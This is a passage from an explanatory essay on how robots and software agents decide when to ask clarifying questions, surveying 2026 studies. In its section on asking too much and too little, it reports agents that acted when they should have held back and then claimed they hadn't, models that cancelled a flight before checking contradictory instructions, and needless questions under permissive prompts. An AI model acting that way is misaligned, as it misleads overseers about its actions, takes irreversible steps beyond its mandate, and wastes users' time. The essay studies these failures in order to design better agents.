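| Planner | Which readings the robot can carry out | "The sink is in the way on the left. Is the right end all right?" | In many designs, the original sentence |
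| Objective layer | Which terms and weights are guesses | "May I take a little longer, to keep the coffee in?" | Conditions that have no term |
| Controller | Accelerations, forces and limits | "I can't do this in one second without spilling. Which matters more?" | Time to wait for an answer |

The language model is the obvious candidate, since it can phrase a question in the owner's own terms before anything has moved. But it may ask about differences in wording that don't affect the outcome. If a toaster blocks the left end of the counter, asking "left or right?" wastes the owner's time.

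The robot system in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* reduces this problem by giving a vision-language model the predicted outcomes of several ways the robot could behave. The model scores how well each fits the instruction. If the instruction is ambiguous, a separate prompt turns the options into one short question. The owner then chooses among things the robot can do, but the options still can't include a condition that none of the predictions shows.

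A **planner** can work out whether an uncertainty affects the route. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), the robot's map includes the probability that each object is an obstacle. The planner searches over hypotheses about which objects are obstacles and uses that search to derive a policy for when to ask. An uncertain obstacle matters only if a useful route passes it, whereas a different target changes the whole plan.

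However, the reading that the robot can carry out may not be the one the owner meant. Suppose the empty mug is out of reach and the full one isn't. A planner that discards impossible readings is left with only the full mug, so it doesn't ask, even if the owner wanted the empty one. The planner should report a discarded reading if it was a likely one.

The **objective layer** can measure how much a guess matters by changing it and solving the problem again. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses this idea to test software agents. Each task is an optimisation problem with some facts missing from the request, which an operator can supply if asked. A solver computes the regret of each fact, meaning the loss that can arise if the agent never learns it, so no annotator has to judge whether a question was worth asking. The test also includes, as controls, facts that do not change the plan.

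The same calculation works for the mug. Raising the spill weight λ from 0.01 to 1 determines whether the counter stays mostly dry, so that choice matters. Replacing λ = 1 with a hard constraint adds only 0.03 seconds and lowers the coffee by half a millimetre, so nobody needs to ask about it. But a robot lacks the complete problem that the solver in *From Questions to Decisions* has, so it would have to try a range of plausible values, and it can't vary a term that nobody has written.

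The owner also can't answer a question about λ. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this problem in software repair, where a question like "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" may be relevant, but most users can't answer it. They trained a small model to ask questions that were relevant and answerable. A coding agent solved about as many problems with this model's questions as with GPT-5's, and the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per problem, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. The users were simulated, and a question counted as answerable if the full problem description contained the answer. A robot would similarly have to translate λ into something the owner can picture, such as one more second or a wet counter.

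Some gaps need no question because the instruction already settles them. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026), which concerns software that turns written descriptions into optimisation problems, includes a check of whether the description supports only one correction to a faulty model. If not, the system needs more information from the user.

The **controller** has the most precise information about physical consequences, but some of it arrives late. When the arm lifts the mug, a force sensor can detect that it is heavy and so probably full, which the camera may have missed. The controller can also report when a deadline conflicts with a spill limit.

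But a controller that sends commands 100 times a second would send 500 while the owner took five seconds to answer. The robot may not be able to stop and wait either. Halfway through the 0.68-second trip, the mug is moving at about 2.2 metres per second. Stopping it without exceeding the spill limit would take about a metre, and only 0.4 metres remain. The controller's information is therefore most useful if the robot simulates the motion before it starts, when there is still time to ask a question.

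### Showing the owner the plan

The robot can show the owner the plan or a preview of the motion instead of asking about a particular gap. The main advantage is that no layer has to detect the gap first. In the Eureka tests, a person spotted the duck walk this way.

What the owner can notice depends on what the robot shows. A written plan may not mention the coffee, and a simulated preview shows a spill only if the simulator models liquids.

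*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from agents that use websites. A language model played the users and judged the work after the agent had finished. Of 800 failed attempts at tasks such as booking or sending something, it rated 56% as successful when it had only the agent's final reply and the open browser tabs, and 27% when it also had a record of what had changed on the site. Real people may judge differently, but the result suggests that a robot should show predicted consequences, such as where the mug ends up and whether anything spills, as well as a description of its steps.

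Review also takes attention on every task, including the many that would have gone well. It suits rare or high-stakes actions, by the same formula as for questions. An owner who has to approve every mug will probably soon approve them without looking.

### Several reports, one question

These strengths and weaknesses suggest dividing the work. Lower layers would report the gaps that change the outcome, and one upper layer, probably the language model, would decide whether to ask and how to phrase the question. Each value would carry a label with its origin (stated, inferred or defaulted). For the owner's instruction, the reports might look like this:

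| Value | Label | If the value is wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| mug_1 | Defaulted | The robot moves the wrong mug | Ask |
| Right end | Inferred from the sink on the left | The mug ends up at the wrong end | Act, and mention the choice |
| 10 cm from the edge | Defaulted | Usually nothing | Act, and change the distance if something is in the way |
| Top acceleration of 10 m/s² | Defaulted | Coffee spills if the mug is full | Wait for the answer about the mug |

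The robot took mug_1 only because it came first on the list, so the chance of error is about 50%. If the penalty for the wrong mug is 1, asking is worth 0.5, which is more than the 0.3 penalty for asking. The answer to "The full mug or the empty one?" also determines how fast the arm can accelerate. If the owner says "the empty one", the arm can move fast, and if the owner says "the full one", the objective layer can add the spill limit without another question. If each layer asked separately, the owner might have to answer three or four questions.

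This complete design is a proposal, but researchers have built and tested parts of it, mostly in software. Among robot systems, the one in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* comes closest because it bases its questions on predicted outcomes, but those questions don't tell the owner which values the robot set by default. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) argues for an explicit task specification that shows how the robot interpreted the requirements and lets people inspect the objects and locations it selected. Origin labels would add the reason for each selection.

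*When to Make a Decision* (2026) adds looking again as another possible response. It describes a planned mobile robot that would inspect the scene more closely when its object detector has low confidence, and ask the user when several similar objects match or the wording is ambiguous. A second look takes the robot some time but doesn't take up the user's. To choose between these responses, the robot needs a report that includes the source of the doubt as well as its size.

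*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate questioner in simulated customer service. The agent uses software tools to look up or change orders and flights. After each tool use, a second model checks whether the result reveals missing information and, if so, writes a question for the customer. Across five agents, this raised the success rate by 3.7% and added an average of only 0.3 steps.

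How the researchers trained the questioner mattered more than having one. In a comparison with one agent, the success rate was 15.4% without a questioner and 14.9% with an untrained one, which stepped in 4.2 times per task. Training that rewarded questions for making the customer's true goal more predictable reduced this to 1.3 times per task and raised the success rate to 17.8%. Training on another model's ratings of question quality lowered the success rate to 13.2%, which suggests that questions can be rated highly without helping the agent.

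This questioner often learns about a gap from a failed tool call. A robot can't rely on failures in the same way, because its failure may be a physical accident, such as spilled coffee. Its lower layers would have to use a simulation or calculation to report the gap before the robot acts.

Labels can't flag a value that is missing. In the earlier trace, the row for keeping the coffee in the mug had no value, so there would be nothing to label. A fixed list of conditions, such as spilling, breaking things and touching people, could help if each one required an entry, even if the entry is "doesn't apply", but it would catch only the conditions on the list. A language model could also label a guess as "inferred" and supply a plausible reason afterwards, so ordinary software should assign labels where it can, for instance by checking whether a value appears in the instruction.

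### Early and late questions

An answer can become less valuable as the agent works, because some of its actions already depend on a guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures this decline in software agents. The researchers removed a detail from each task and restored it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the fully specified task would normally take. The agents could not ask for the detail, so the results measure the value of the information, not the agents' skill at noticing that it was missing.

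The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. The tool tasks were short jobs using several online services, and the repair tasks involved fixing real software.

| Missing detail | Given at the start | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Source of data, tool tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
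| Goal, repair tasks | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Constraint, repair tasks | 81% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On the tool tasks, agents had to receive a missing goal almost immediately for it to help much. On the repair tasks, even very late answers helped, presumably because an agent can rewrite code. The table therefore doesn't support the general claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences may be due to chance.

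Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of office tasks in which the agents could ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50% of the way through, which is too late to help when the goal is missing. These models are now old, and a newer one might ask earlier.

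### Asking too much and too little

Telling an agent to ask more, or less, changes how often it asks but doesn't reliably improve its choice of when to ask. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that build statistical models from data. In one set of tasks, they hid which of two columns the agent should predict. In another, they hid the measure that would score its predictions, much as a robot's instruction can omit the objective. They paired each ambiguous task with a clear version of the same task.

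When the agents were not invited to ask, they predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the ambiguous runs. Their working notes sometimes acknowledged the ambiguity, but at most 4% of final answers flagged the choice in a way that would let the user change it. This is a good reason to make the label a required field, because a model may otherwise not report a guess, even when its notes acknowledge the ambiguity.

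The researchers then let each agent ask one question before it started, under either a permissive prompt or a cautious one that discouraged needless questions. The permissive prompt led to many questions about clear tasks. In the column tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's needless questions were about style. With the cautious prompt, GPT-5.4 chose a default without asking in every task with a hidden measure. The cautious prompt worked well for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the column tasks, where it asked questions in 94% of the ambiguous tasks and none of the clear ones. But no agent did well on both sets with the same prompt.

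Training can improve a model's choice between asking and answering, as *CLEAT* also found. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li and colleagues first prompted a small model to make this choice for questions on financial tables. It asked for clarification on about 33% of ambiguous questions and 41% of clear ones, so it was more likely to ask when it didn't need to. Their trained version asked on about 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones.

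High stakes alone don't seem to make agents more careful. *AgentAbstain* tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The best model handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs, while random choice could not exceed 25%. The models refused or asked for clarification in 63% of responses when the task would change something, such as by sending money, and in 62% when it would only produce a report.

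In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed it hadn't. Other agents acted before checking whether they could finish. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A robot's software should therefore use a component outside the language model to weigh the harm a mistake could do, and should check any claim that the robot has not moved against the record of its joint movements.

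Even when agents ask questions, they often don't ask about what the user left out. In *PersonaCUABench*, nine models asked 609 questions in total. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, while 53% were about one the user had already stated and 23% were about neither. Some of the questions about stated requirements were still useful, because some users had asked to review the work before the agent went ahead, and agents often asked them to confirm.

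Li and colleagues also forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its average score on the users' requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could easily be chance. The simulated users partly explain the lack of improvement, because 78% of their answers in the main test added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted it. The result shows that forcing a question is not enough to improve the score, but it is weak evidence about the value of real owners' answers, because real owners know what they want better than the simulated users did.

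### When the agent has an arm

A robot can use the same value calculation as software agents, as long as the calculation penalizes errors according to whether the robot can undo them. A software agent can still use a late answer to repair its code. A robot can move a misplaced mug back, but it can't undo a spill or a burn, so the timing results from software are likely to be too optimistic for constraints on motion. Gulati and colleagues measured how the value of an answer declines with delay for software agents, but no robot experiment has measured this in the same way.

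A robot also needs something safe to do while it waits. A parked arm can stay still. An arm holding a full mug might first have to lower it slowly to the counter, and the system should plan that fallback before the motion begins. The owner may also have left the room. Oyama and colleagues' robot takes the most probable object after a single question, which is sensible for a cup but not for a bowl that may be metal. If a mistake would be serious and no one answers, the robot should leave the task undone and say so.

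The robot has to settle each question before the first movement that depends on the answer. It needs to know which mug before the gripper closes, which end before the arm moves sideways, and how far from the edge before the arm slows down. Because the sideways move takes only a second or so, the robot has to ask about both the end and the distance before starting it. On a longer errand, these deadlines are further apart. A robot fetching a mug from another room can set off at once and ask which mug on the way, because every reading of the instruction begins with the same drive.
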